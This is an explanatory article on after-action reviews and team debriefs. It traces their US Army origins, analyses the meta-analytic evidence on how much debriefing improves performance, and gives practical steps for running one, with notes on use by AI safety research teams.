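# After-action reviews and team debriefs: how to run them, what they achieve, and how AI safety teams can use them

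## What a debrief is and how the US Army came to adopt it

An after-action review (AAR) is a short, structured discussion in which the people who took part in an event work out what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what they will do next time. Researchers working for the US Army developed it in the 1970s to learn from training exercises. Hospital teams, flight crews and fire crews have since adopted versions of it. "Debrief" is the general word for a team discussion of a specific recent event, held to learn, not to grade anyone, and the AAR is the Army's form of debrief. An after-action report is a written document of findings and recommendations, not a discussion.

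*Improved Tactical Engagement Simulation Training Techniques* (Bosley, Onoszko and colleagues, 1979) contains a sample exchange for soldiers learning to lead AARs. Two small units have just fought a mock battle with blanks, and the men are identified by the numbers on their helmets. Working down a list of who shot whom, the leader asks No. 55 how he managed to shoot No. 72. No. 72 interrupts to say that he was under cover the whole time and nobody could have hit him. The leader tells him his turn will come, then asks No. 55 to speak to No. 72 directly and point out both positions on a model of the terrain. No. 55 explains that No. 72 was underneath a log and gave himself away when he turned around. No. 72 says he was there to guard the flank and could hardly see out. The leader remarks that cover can look good from one spot and very different from another. He asks what No. 72 might do next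 time, and No. 72 answers that he would pick a better position.

All of this would take a couple of minutes. No. 72 works out for himself that he chose badly, from what the man who shot him says, without the leader ever telling him so.

### The questions

*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), a history written for the Army's behavioral research institute, breaks the AAR down into three questions: what happened, why it happened, and how the unit can improve. In practice, the question of what should have happened comes first. It is the first item on the list in the U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports*. Under the Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), the facilitator opens with an overview of the plan and leads the discussion by asking questions rather than giving verdicts.

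That opening question is easy to skip because everyone present thinks they know the plan. Morrison and Meliza illustrate its purpose with a fictional case in which a tank platoon fails to provide covering fire and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. The company begins its AAR by establishing that the plan implicitly required the first platoon to hold a position from which it could see the enemy and shoot, though nobody had spelled this out. The company can then see why the platoon's late arrival at its position mattered, and look for ways to coordinate movement with covering fire. If the discussion had started with "what happened", it could easily have become an argument about whether the first platoon had let the second one down.

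The Army's 1993 definition, which Morrison and Meliza quote, also calls for a focus on "performance standards". A performance standard, set before the event, defines what it means to do the task well. Without one, the group has to decide what good work looks like after it knows the result.

### What counts as a debrief

*Debriefs* (Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2018) broadly defines a debrief as a work meeting in which people interpret and try to learn from a recent event on which they collaborated. It lists critiques, huddles, hot washes (brief discussions right after an exercise or emergency) and post mortems among the other names for a debrief. Debriefs vary a lot in how structured they are. After a patient falls, a hospital team may hold a "post-fall huddle" with set questions and a reporting form, while a fire crew may just talk for a while after each call.

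Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) needed a stricter definition for *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, which pooled studies and found that debriefs improve performance on average. They defined a debrief by four elements and excluded any study whose sessions lacked one of them.

A debrief requires *active self-learning*, which means that participants discover some of the lessons themselves. If a coach watches someone work and then tells them how to improve, that is feedback rather than a debrief, even if the feedback is very good.

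A debrief has *developmental intent*, meaning that its main purpose is improvement and it is not used to punish. This excludes performance appraisals. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite appraisal research showing that raters judge less accurately when they know that administrative decisions depend on their ratings. The people being rated become defensive and share less when they think they may be punished.

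The group discusses a *specific event*. A conversation about a team's general strengths and weaknesses doesn't qualify, and neither does "360-degree" feedback, in which colleagues at every level rate a person's overall competence.

A debrief draws on *several sources of information*. Either several team members contribute what they saw, or one person reviews the event with at least one outside source, such as an observer or a video recording. A private diary doesn't count, even if the writer is honest, because it records only one person's account.

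The exchange between No. 55 and No. 72 has all four elements, but many meetings called debriefs would not. If a manager gathers the team after a launch and explains what went wrong, the meeting lacks the first element and probably the last. It may still be worth holding, but the measured gains from debriefing are not evidence that it works.

### From the umpire's critique to the AAR

Before the 1970s, the Army usually gave feedback on mock battles through a performance critique. Nobody could tell objectively who had hit whom, so umpires decided. Morrison and Meliza report that an umpire judged an assault on a defended position by factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the fighting had ended, the senior umpire announced the outcome and lectured the troops on their tactics. The lecture was often negative and rested mostly on opinion. Soldiers resented it and resisted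 the criticism, and by the early 1970s a consensus was forming that critiques did more harm than good.

A better model already existed in the group interviews of S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist serving as an Army historian in the Second World War. Marshall had found that he could not reconstruct battles from official records, so he began assembling the survivors soon after the fighting and leading them through it together, question by question. According to Morrison and Meliza, he and his associates held more than 2,000 such interviews in Europe alone. The designers of the AAR wanted it to be just as factual and non-punitive.

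*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) includes the recollections of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall in Korea in 1953. Marshall interviewed about half a dozen tired enlisted men in a sandbag bunker, with none of their officers present, and promised them anonymity. He asked where each man had been, what he had seen and what others had done, took a few notes, and tried to fit their answers together. Brennan thought this worked very well, but he asked Marshall whether the men might be telling a general what they thought he wanted to hear. Marshall replied with something like "It's the best we can do."

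That was a fair worry, and Marshall's reputation has suffered since. His most famous claim was that fewer than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. Brennan remembered the subject coming up only incidentally, and Chambers concludes that the figure was probably a guess. John Westover, Marshall's aide in Europe, could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired, according to a History News Network account of the historian Roger Spiller's criticisms. Westover also called Marshall's count of his own interviews, 400 or 600, an obvious exaggeration, and thought a hundred more likely. Brennan's account supports using group interviews to reconstruct a sequence of events, but it doesn't support statistics that nobody systematically collected. Morrison and Meliza are therefore too generous when they describe the combat interview as a source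 of "objective and reliable" information.

Unlike Marshall, the AAR's designers had a record of who shot whom. In 1971 General William Westmoreland, then the Army's Chief of Staff, told a board of officers to find better ways of training units. The board wanted a system of lasers and detectors, but that would take at least 12 years to develop and field, so it asked the Army Research Institute for something quicker. The institute's solution for infantry was SCOPES (Squad Combat Operations Exercises, Simulation). *REALTRAIN* (Shriver, Mathers and colleagues, 1975) describes the equipment. Each soldier had a six-power telescope on his rifle and a two-digit number, three inches high, on his helmet. To "shoot" an opponent, he read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and called the number out to a controller. The controller radioed a counterpart on the other side, who took the victim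 out of the battle. The whole process took five to ten seconds. The REALTRAIN system extended the idea to tanks and antitank weapons.

A central station logged the time and weapon for each casualty, and this log became the agenda for the AAR. A soldier who didn't know why he had been killed in the exercise could now hear from the enemy who had spotted him what gave him away. Soldiers seem to have wanted this kind of discussion anyway, since Morrison and Meliza report that participants in early trials gathered of their own accord to work out what had happened.

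Morrison and Meliza set the old method and the new one side by side:

| | Performance critique | AAR |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' part | Passive audience | Active participants |
| Main topic | Errors | The sequence of events |
| Communication | One-way, from the leader | Two-way |
| Atmosphere | Defensive | Open to suggestion |
| Teaching style | Lecture | Guided discovery |
| Who explains why things happened | Exercise leader and controllers | Participants, the opposing force, and exercise leaders and controllers |
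| Basis for what happened | Subjective judgment | Objective indicators of performance |

They single out the last row as the critical difference, and the other rows seem to depend on it. When the umpire's verdict is the only evidence, the umpire has to lecture because nobody else has anything to contribute. Once both sides accept the casualty list, the leader can ask questions instead. Most teams outside a training ground, including AI safety teams, start without an agreed record like this and have to compile their own before an AAR can work as its designers intended.

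Leaders kept giving critiques even when they had good records. For *The Role of the After Action Review Leader in REALTRAIN*, researchers observed 19 early AARs run by seven leaders. Many of the leaders were used to acting as critics and found the more permissive role difficult. Their troops, who knew whom they had shot, tended to argue or "clam up". Bosley and colleagues wrote their guide, with its sample exchange, partly to counter leaders' habit of critiquing.

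### How the Army adopted it

The Army's training command began introducing SCOPES in January 1974, before anyone had carried out the usual validation. Shriver and colleagues say the Army went ahead because a proper field trial would have cost a great deal, troops and commanders were enthusiastic, the method looked obviously right, and the Army had no other realistic form of tactical training.

The early data are limited. Three tank platoons ran an ambush exercise three times and lost 73, 50 and then 36 percent of their tanks. In a village-clearing exercise, the losses were 73, 73 and 64 percent. Their opponents also improved with practice, which may hide some of the platoons' improvement, but there was no comparison group, and the researchers called the results only suggestive. In a survey of 45 participants, 84 percent considered the AAR a valuable part of the experience. Later studies by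 the institute found that the SCOPES and REALTRAIN programs did train tactical skills. As Morrison and Meliza point out, none of these studies evaluated the AAR separately, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the discussion rather than the telescopes.

The lasers arrived in 1980 as the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES). They scored hits more accurately and needed far fewer controllers. The Army first used them at its National Training Center, where large mock battles against a highly trained opposing force began in 1982. Instruments tracked the fighting, and observer-controllers, who were trainers from outside the unit, watched it and then led the AARs. The center used the AAR as its main form of feedback, which did much to raise the method's standing in the rest of the Army. By the late 1990s, nearly all the Army's collective training centered on the AAR,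 and other services and foreign militaries had copied it. The AAR remains Army doctrine. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announced the latest circular on the subject, TC 7-0.1, shortly after it appeared.

### Postmortems, investigations and trauma debriefing

A postmortem or retrospective happens once, at the end of a project. Often one person writes it, and often the organization publishes it. An AAR is part of a repeating cycle. In the REALTRAIN model, a unit fought, held its AAR, and then either repeated the exercise or moved on to a harder one, so soldiers could soon test their conclusions. Institute guidance for a later simulator program called for an AAR about every two hours. A postmortem can be more thorough than any AAR but still come too late to help the team that did the work. Darling and Parry's longer study of the Army's practice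 reflects this contrast in its title, *From Post-Mortem to Living Practice*, and they drew on that study in *Learning about Emergent Learning, Part 1* (2004).

A formal investigation differs from a debrief in its purpose, not necessarily in its rigor or paperwork. The post-fall huddle is quite formal and looks for root causes, but it is still a debrief. An investigation may have to establish who was responsible, and discipline or legal action may follow. People who guard their words in appraisals will presumably be at least as careful in an investigation. An organization may well need both a debrief and an investigation after a serious incident, but it shouldn't try to do both in one meeting.

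Psychological debriefing shares little with the AAR beyond the name. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed its best-known form in the 1980s for emergency crews after traumatic events. A group discusses the event and members' reactions to it, usually in one session within about three days, to try to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) describes a Cochrane review of 15 randomized trials that found no consistent benefit, and signs of harm in two trials. Critics reasonably objected that those two trials treated individual accident and burn victims rather than working teams, sometimes in sessions of under an hour, and that the debriefed patients had worse injuries to begin with. But when Stileman and Jones looked only at work-related trauma, they still found no consistent benefit. *The Effectiveness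 of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* (Ancarani, Garijo Añaños and colleagues, 2025) found mixed results across six studies, including possible harm. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Bandelow, 2026) recommends strongly against debriefing people immediately after trauma.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded trauma debriefing from their analysis, so the performance gains they found are no reason to expect an AAR to protect anyone's mental health, and it should not be presented as therapy. A team that has had a distressing experience needs another kind of support. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma* (Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg, 2026) found neutral-to-adverse results for debriefing among staff whose work exposes them to traumatic material, while the qualitative studies it reviewed favored supervision and access to informal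 support.

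## How much debriefs improve performance

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies of debriefs, gives good reason to think that debriefs help people get better at a task they are practicing. Nearly all the evidence comes from training exercises rather than ordinary work. Trainers and consultants often repeat the paper's claim that debriefs improve performance by about 25 percent, but that figure doesn't mean what most readers would assume.

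### The main result

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli looked for studies that measured performance before and after a debrief. Of the 1,561 references they found, 31 studies qualified, and only two of those were unpublished. The studies contained 46 independent samples with 2,136 units, each a person or a whole team depending on the study. More than half of the samples were medical. The debriefs averaged 18 minutes, and participants typically had about three.

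To combine results measured on different scales, the paper uses an effect size called *d*. This is the average score with debriefing minus the average without it, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. Across all 46 samples *d* was 0.67, meaning that scores averaged 0.67 standard deviations higher with debriefing. The effect was almost the same for teams (0.66) and individuals (0.71).

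Three studies reported effects of 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71, which are hard to believe for a short conversation. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the methods or subject matter to explain these outliers. They kept them in the headline figure but also reported the results without them, which lowers *d* to 0.54. The remaining studies agree much better, and most of the variation among them is what chance would produce in small samples. Without the outliers, they estimate that the effect in most settings like those studied is between 0.35 and 0.73. For practical purposes, 0.54 is probably a better figure to use than the headline one.

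The average effect was also larger in studies that used subjective ratings (*d* = 1.07) than in studies that used objective measures, such as simulator scores (*d* = 0.58). Some of the ratings came from the participants themselves, who may well have felt that they had improved because they had just discussed how to improve.

### What the "25 percent" means

The paper labels its percentages as increases in performance, but they match shifts in percentile rank. If scores follow a bell curve, a team at the average of the undebriefed group is at the 50th percentile. If debriefing raises its score by 0.67 standard deviations, the team moves to about the 75th percentile of that group, a gain of 25 percentile points. The paper's percentage is 100 × (Φ(*d*) − 0.5), where Φ(*d*) is the share of a bell curve below a point *d* standard deviations above the mean.

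| *d* | Percentile reached, 100 × Φ(*d*) | Shift from the 50th percentile | Percentage in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (without outliers) | 70.54 | 20.54 | 21 |
| 0.67 (all samples) | 74.86 | 24.86 | 25 |
| 1.20 (largest subgroup) | 88.49 | 38.49 | 38 |

The other percentages in the paper's tables fit the same formula to within rounding.

A gain of 25 percentile points can correspond to a large or a small change in output, depending on how much scores vary. *Debriefing of clinical resuscitation performance* (Nabecker, Cortegiani and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2008 study by Edelson and colleagues, in which hospital staff had weekly debriefings on cardiac arrests they had treated. Chest compressions averaged 50 mm deep with debriefing and 44 mm without it, with a standard deviation of 10 mm in both groups. The formula converts this difference (*d* = 0.6) to "23 percent",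 but the compressions were only 14 percent deeper. The compression rate rose from 100 to 105 a minute, an increase of 5 percent, for which the formula gives about 17 percent.

The average team that debriefed did about as well as a team at the 75th percentile of teams that didn't, or at the 71st percentile if the outliers are left out. This doesn't mean that a debriefed team will produce a quarter more work.

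The numbers become less accurate as people repeat them. *Why Your Corporate Team Can’t Afford to Skip Debriefs*, a page by the training company Afterburner, says Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a 23 percent gain from rudimentary debriefs, 38 percent from structured ones and an additional 27 percent from a third-party facilitator. In the paper, 38 percent is the gain from team debriefs in studies that measured team performance, regardless of how the debriefs were structured. The 27 percent is the whole effect of facilitated debriefs, so it can't be added to the other figures. The only 23 percent in the results is the gain from debriefs held without video or similar aids.

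### Which debriefs work best

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also compared different kinds of debrief. The table gives their figures with and without the three outliers, with the number of samples for each in parentheses.

| Kind of debrief or study | *d*, all samples | *d*, without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Team debrief about teamwork, team performance measured | 1.20 (10) | 0.55 (8) |
| Team debrief about teamwork, individual performance measured | 0.41 (6) | 0.41 (6) |
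| With a facilitator | 0.75 (34) | 0.53 (31) |
| Without a facilitator | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |
| Highly structured | 0.69 (13) | 0.56 (11) |
| Moderately structured | 0.54 (18) | 0.54 (18) |
| With video or other aids | 0.66 (33) | 0.53 (31) |
| Without aids | 0.62 (6) | 0.62 (6) |
| Simulated task | 0.70 (40) | 0.53 (37) |
| Real task | 0.56 (6) | 0.56 (6) |

The paper's firmest advice is to align debriefs. A team debrief is aligned if the whole team takes part, the discussion aims to improve the team, and the researchers then measure how the team performs. Alignment is sensible, but it probably doesn't triple the effect. The effect is 1.20 with alignment and 0.41 without it. However, two of the three outliers are among the ten aligned samples, and excluding them reduces the 1.20 to 0.55. Some of the remaining difference comes from what the researchers measured, not from the debrief itself.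 If a surgical team discusses how its members hand over to each other, a test of each surgeon's stitching will miss most of the benefit.

The figures for facilitation look just as dramatic but are even less reliable. The figure of 0.25 for debriefs without a facilitator comes from two samples totaling 53 units, which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli say is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

The figures also don't show that more structure is better. Highly structured debriefs outperform moderately structured ones only when the outliers are included, and only one study looked at debriefs with no structure at all (0.32). *Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings* tests the question more directly by comparing groups that debriefed simulated emergencies with and without a written guide. The guide kept groups from repeating topics and made sure they covered the teamwork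 principles relevant to each case, but it had no detectable effect on teamwork in the last case.

Using video in debriefs made little difference in the 2013 paper. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli suggest that researchers had already designed and led the debriefs well, leaving little for video to improve.

### Should a facilitator lead?

*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) pooled a larger set of 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an overall *d* of 0.79. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, while Keiser and Arthur counted several outcomes of training, so the higher figure doesn't mean that debriefs had become more effective since 2013. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of Keiser and Arthur's paper for child welfare agencies, lists the outcomes as attitudes, knowledge, processes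 such as communication, and task performance.

Alignment and an objective record of what happened, such as a video or documents, both helped consistently in this larger pool. The result for objective records conflicts with the 2013 finding on video, but it is more credible because only six of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's samples went without such aids. It also fits the Army's experience with its casualty logs. Structure helped in the military but made little difference in healthcare. QIC-WD turns this into general advice that structure isn't important, which omits the military result.

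Surprisingly, Keiser and Arthur found the largest effects among teams when the team led its own review, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found effects three times as large with a facilitator as without one.

Most of this conflict goes away once teams and individuals are separated. According to QIC-WD, team reviews worked better when self-led, but reviews of an individual's own performance worked better when led by an expert in the subject. This makes sense because teammates can tell each other what they saw, while someone reviewing their own work may miss a mistake or not know what they should have done. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's comparison mixed the two, and half of their samples consisted of individuals. Their unfacilitated group also had only 53 units, so the comparison could easily have come out differently.

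Self-led and facilitated reviews also differ less than their names imply. A self-led team can still use a set of questions and a recording, and Keiser and Arthur found that self-led reviews did especially well with objective records. A facilitator may do very little. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022), a research assistant asked six fixed questions and kept the discussion to ten minutes, which a team member could have done.

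A team that has agreed on its questions and kept a good record of events can therefore reasonably lead its own debrief. An outside expert is more useful to a person reviewing individual work, and probably to a team too inexperienced to recognize its own errors. How someone leads a debrief may matter more than whether they come from outside the team. In *Team learning*, Hebles, Rossel and Yániz studied 23 work teams in Chile and concluded that effective debriefings depended on what facilitators did, though they judged effectiveness by the quality of the discussion, not by later performance. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a 2026 pilot trial, teamwork improved with both kinds of debriefing, although participants rated the facilitated sessions as more effective.

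### Debriefs compared with other training

A team could spend its time on a workshop or a lecture instead of a debrief. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) allows a rough comparison. It included only studies with a control group that received no teamwork training, a stricter rule than Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's. Across all kinds of teamwork training, the average effect size for team performance was 0.92, or 0.58 without five outlying results.

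Ten of the interventions were team reviews. Their average effect was 0.69, compared with 0.57 for simulations, 0.55 for workshops and 0.41 for lectures, but these differences could easily be due to chance. "Team reviews" also included briefings before a task and monitoring during it, so 0.69 is not the effect of debriefs alone.

This is useful support for the 2013 result, but it isn't independent, because the two pools share studies. A 2008 study by Smith-Jentsch and colleagues, in which teams learned to correct their own teamwork, is an extreme outlier in both. McEwan and colleagues also excluded training in the technical side of a task, so their result doesn't cover much of what a research team would want to discuss, such as whether it ran the right experiment.

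Of the 45 performance results left after outliers were removed, 39 came from newly formed teams and 25 from laboratory experiments. The six results from existing teams showed a larger average effect, 0.99 compared with 0.54 for new teams. That is encouraging for real workplaces, but six results are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### How much of the gain is just practice?

People usually get better at a task by repeating it, which is a serious problem for the 2013 meta-analysis. Of its 46 samples, 29 had no separate control group and compared people or teams only with their own earlier performance, so any gain from practice in those samples counts as a gain from debriefing.

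The experiment by Muñoz and colleagues shows how large the practice effect can be. Students in Chile played a computer game in which they had to escape a burning high-rise. They scored points for getting out quickly, staying healthy, and taking actions such as raising the alarm. After a first attempt and a video tutorial, everyone played four more sessions. The researchers randomly assigned students either to a ten-minute AAR in pairs after each of those four sessions or to an unrelated reading task. Eighty-four students came back about 12 weeks later for another four sessions, set in a hotel instead of an office.

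The students who had no AARs improved from an average of 760 points in the first session to 1,293 in the fifth, a gain of about one standard deviation. In a study without a control group, the same improvement would have looked like a debriefing effect larger than the average in any of these meta-analyses.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli reasonably reply that the 17 samples with an untreated control group showed about the same effect as the rest (0.72 against 0.63, or 0.52 against 0.56 without outliers). If practice explained everything, the controlled studies should have shown a much smaller effect. But many of the studies were quasi-experiments, which didn't assign teams to debriefing at random, so the teams that debriefed may have differed in other ways. The comparison also depends on how much the control group practiced. Muñoz and colleagues point to a study of medical residents in which the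 control group had no practice on the simulator before the final test, so nobody can separate the effects of debriefing and practice.

The AARs made no measurable difference to scores in the fire game. Students who had them went from 939 to 1,407 points, a slightly smaller gain than the control group's. But after every session they rated their own learning higher than the control group rated theirs, by 0.78 to 1.03 standard deviations. They were also more likely to say that they had a clear objective for the next session and knew how to work toward it. This is a good reason not to judge a debrief by whether people say they found it useful.

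One null result doesn't overturn a meta-analysis. The players were students working on an individual task, and the study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. After each session, the control group also answered six questions about its goals and results, which may have prompted some of the reflection an AAR is meant to produce.

### Do the gains last?

Most studies test people soon after the debrief, so there is much less evidence on whether the lessons last. A team that debriefs a project in March and starts a similar one in September needs to remember them for six months.

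Muñoz and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether AARs prevent skill decay, the loss of a skill during a period without practice. After the 12-week gap, the AAR group's average had fallen by 106 points and the control group's by 22. The AAR group then recovered a little faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment was a poor test of decay, though, because the AAR group hadn't learned more than the control group before the gap and so had no extra skill to lose.

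An earlier randomized trial by Morgan and colleagues had a somewhat better result. Practicing anesthetists who had a debrief after a simulated crisis scored 3.5 percent higher six to nine months later, while the control group's scores stayed the same. The anesthetists had only one practice session, which may be why the effect was so small.

*Adding video-debriefing to Helping-Babies-Breathe training*, a trial in Uganda, followed health workers who had learned to resuscitate newborns.

 

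In the Ugandan trial, workers whose training included video debriefing scored 95 percent on ventilating a baby with a bag and mask immediately after training, and workers with standard training scored 86 percent. The debriefed workers still scored 95 percent at one month and at six months, while the others scored 93 and then 91 percent. Chance could explain the six-month gap. *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, a small randomized trial comparing computer debriefing with no debriefing, has a similar pattern, with a clear advantage in nontechnical skills at the first session and a less certain one at the second.

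Debriefing may therefore speed up learning more than it raises the level people eventually reach. Faster learning is still useful if early mistakes are serious. Muñoz and colleagues suggest asking participants to summarize the lessons at the end of each session, or to recall them sometime before they next need them. Their experiment didn't test either suggestion, but recalling something is a well-established way to remember it, and doing so takes a few minutes.

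### Missing studies and real workplaces

Researchers are more likely to publish a study that found an effect, so a meta-analysis of published work may overstate the benefit. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli saw no sign of this in the spread of their results. They calculated that it would take 108 missing studies with null results to pull the average below 0.20, but only 16 to pull it below 0.50. Their pool included two unpublished studies, too few to show much about what such studies tend to find. The thesis *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review* is an example of work that is easy to miss. Psychology students held AARs in fixed groups for a semester, either online or face to face, and the AARs did not improve their performance.

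A bigger gap is the shortage of studies in real workplaces. Only six of the 46 samples in the 2013 paper involved real tasks. Their average effect of 0.56 is close to the figure for simulations, which is somewhat reassuring. QIC-WD also notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training.

Researchers have studied debriefs of real work most closely in hospital resuscitation, and the results are mixed. Nabecker and colleagues found ten studies of debriefing after actual cardiac arrests, none randomized, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Five of the studies recorded whether patients survived with good brain function. In one, on children in intensive care, 50 percent did with debriefing and 29 percent did without it. Three of the five found no effect.

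The fifth study compared hospitals across the UK. Debriefing right after the event was associated with slightly better odds of a good outcome, although the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Debriefing later was associated with about 30 percent lower odds. Late debriefs probably don't harm patients, and hospitals that rely on them may well differ in other ways. But if we discount the bad result for that reason, the good results from similar studies deserve the same suspicion. Nabecker and colleagues describe the overall findings as neutral to positive, which doesn't reflect this negative result, and they make only a weak recommendation in favor of debriefing.

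Newer studies have done little to fill the gap, because many compare one kind of debrief with another. *A comparison of rapid cycle deliberate practice and traditional reflective debriefing* (2024) involved 164 emergency department staff in 28 workshops. It can help a trainer choose between the two formats, but without a group that had no debrief, it can't show that either works better than more practice. In *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting*, Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues (2024) studied real anesthesia teams, who used a debriefing app between two procedures. Their pilot compared each team's second procedure with its first, so practice alone could explain any improvement. Keiser examined 91 studies in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that technology is common in AARs but that researchers have mostly treated it as a side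 issue.

### What a debrief costs

The staff time a debrief takes is its length multiplied by the number of people attending, plus the time someone spends preparing it and writing it up. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's samples, the average team had 5.25 members and the average session lasted 17.85 minutes, which comes to about 1.6 person-hours per session, or about 5 person-hours over the average of 3.28 sessions. These figures leave out preparation and any outside facilitator.

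A workplace debrief will often take longer. Suppose six people meet for an hour, one of them spends two hours beforehand assembling a record of events, and someone spends another hour writing up the decisions. If the team does this once a month and each member works 160 hours, those nine person-hours are a little under 1 percent of its time. The team recovers that time if the debrief saves each person an hour and a half of work a month, for instance by preventing one badly specified experiment.

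This kind of break-even estimate is safer than multiplying the team's payroll by 25 percent, which would treat a shift in percentile rank as extra output. Sessions don't have to be long. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no relationship between length and effect in the 17 samples that reported length, and according to QIC-WD, going beyond 20 minutes helped individuals more than teams. A team that doubts the value of debriefs could start with 20-minute sessions and would lose little if they didn't help.

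### Work with slow feedback and no fixed standard

Nearly all of these studies used tasks that people could soon repeat and that researchers could score. The results of an AI safety research project, a grant round or a policy campaign, however, may take a year or more to arrive, the next project may not resemble the last one, and colleagues may disagree about what good work would have looked like. None of the studies described here measured the effect of debriefing on work like this, so neither 0.54 nor 0.67 is an estimate for it. QIC-WD speculates that the benefits might extend to larger projects and initiatives.

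Debriefs may have a smaller effect on research teams because a soldier or a nurse in a simulator can test a conclusion within hours and drop it if it was wrong, while a research team may follow a mistaken lesson for a whole project before anything contradicts it, or forget a correct one before it is needed. But the effect could also be larger, because research and policy teams often have no clear signal of how they did, and a debrief may be the only time they compare what they did with what they intended. In the fire game, even students without an AAR saw their score after every attempt.

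Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to start with the work that most resembles the tasks in the studies. A research team repeatedly sets up experiments, a grantmaker assesses batches of applications, and a policy team briefs one official after another. The team can write down beforehand what doing the task well would mean, keep a dated record as it works, and reread its conclusions just before doing the task again. It can also count something concrete, such as experiments rerun because of a setup error, and see whether the number falls over the following months.

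## Preparing and running an after-action review, step by step

The U.S. Army divides an AAR into four phases: planning, preparing, conducting and following up, of which only the third is a meeting. The most detailed instructions in this section come from the Army's 2013 Leader's Guide. Current doctrine is Training Circular 7-0.1, published in February 2025. The Army's chapter-by-chapter summary of the circular has the same four phases and most of the same choices, so the older guide is still useful for detail.

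### Plan the review before the work starts

The commander schedules the AARs while planning the exercise. Good times to stop for one are just after a leader issues orders, when the unit arrives at a new position, or when it secures an objective. The plan also specifies which tasks the AAR will cover, who will observe them, who will lead the discussion, who will attend, and what maps or models the group will need. If a team waits until after the exercise to plan the review, it may find that nobody observed the part it most wants to discuss.

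An AAR can be formal or informal. Leaders start planning a formal one six to eight weeks ahead, when they finalize the training plan. They inspect a site, arrange terrain models or video, and rehearse. An informal one takes almost no preparation. In the guide's example, a squad has just destroyed an enemy observation post, and its leader uses pinecones to represent the squad members as they talk through the fight from start to finish. Participants discuss the same questions in both kinds, but this squad can use its conclusions later in the same exercise. The informal version is the sensible default for most small teams.

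Everyone in a squad or platoon attends its AAR. In a company or larger unit that may be impractical, so attendance may be limited to the unit's leaders, the opposing commander and a few other key people. The Army allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, about an hour for a company, and about two hours for a battalion or larger unit. Morrison and Meliza give the same figures from the Army's 1993 circular, so the figures stayed the same for at least 20 years. A platoon has a few dozen soldiers, so a team of six should be able to cover a lot in 40 minutes.

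Choosing the facilitator is harder. The Army lets either a leader from the unit or an outside observer-controller do it, and it chooses observers for experience over rank. A staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant makes a better observer for a tank platoon than a higher-ranking sergeant who has not. Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, reports that squad leaders can run their own squads' reviews well, but that leaders of larger units are often too intimidating. He writes that most Army experts prefer someone with less at stake, such as a staff officer outside the chain of command.

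*Посібник із застосування в умовах війни After-Action Review* (2024), a wartime guide to AARs by the Ukrainian volunteer project Вдосконалення в дії (roughly "Perfecting in Action"), gives beginners the opposite advice. It recommends that the commander or instructor lead the first few AARs, because soldiers who are new to the practice may mistake an observer for an inspector and hold back. Both pieces of advice aim to choose a leader who makes people willing to talk. A trusted outsider is probably better than the boss, but the boss is probably better than an outsider the team suspects of grading it.

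### Prepare a record and pick a few issues

The facilitator reads the orders and the performance standards before the exercise and again just before the AAR. During the exercise, observers write down what they see and hear in the order it happens, with times, places and names. A notebook or some index cards will do. The times matter most because they let the facilitator merge several people's notes into one sequence.

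The Army's training centers have much more information to work with. Garvin describes exercises for 3,000 to 4,000 people with about 600 observer-controllers, or one for every five to seven participants. Instruments track vehicles and laser hits, cameras film key locations, and audiotapes record what units told each other and when. Soldiers in the field usually have none of this and must pool their memories, which Garvin compares to majority rule. He recommends holding the AAR the same day if possible and agreeing on how to settle conflicting accounts.

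Majority rule is a poor way to establish facts, since the group can outvote the only person who could see what happened. A team that works through email, chat and shared documents can often avoid this problem, because its tools have already recorded who did what and when. Someone still has to turn those records into a one-page timeline before the meeting.

The facilitator then decides how to order the discussion. The Army offers three options:

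- Chronological order is the easiest to follow and helps people remember what happened.
- Order by function takes one kind of work at a time, such as intelligence or supply, and follows it through the whole event. The Army finds this useful for training staff sections.
- Order by key events or themes covers only what bears on the training objectives, and works well when time is short.

These can be combined. The Ukrainian project suggests going through events in order until the group finds a function that caused trouble, following that function through the whole operation, and then returning to the timeline.

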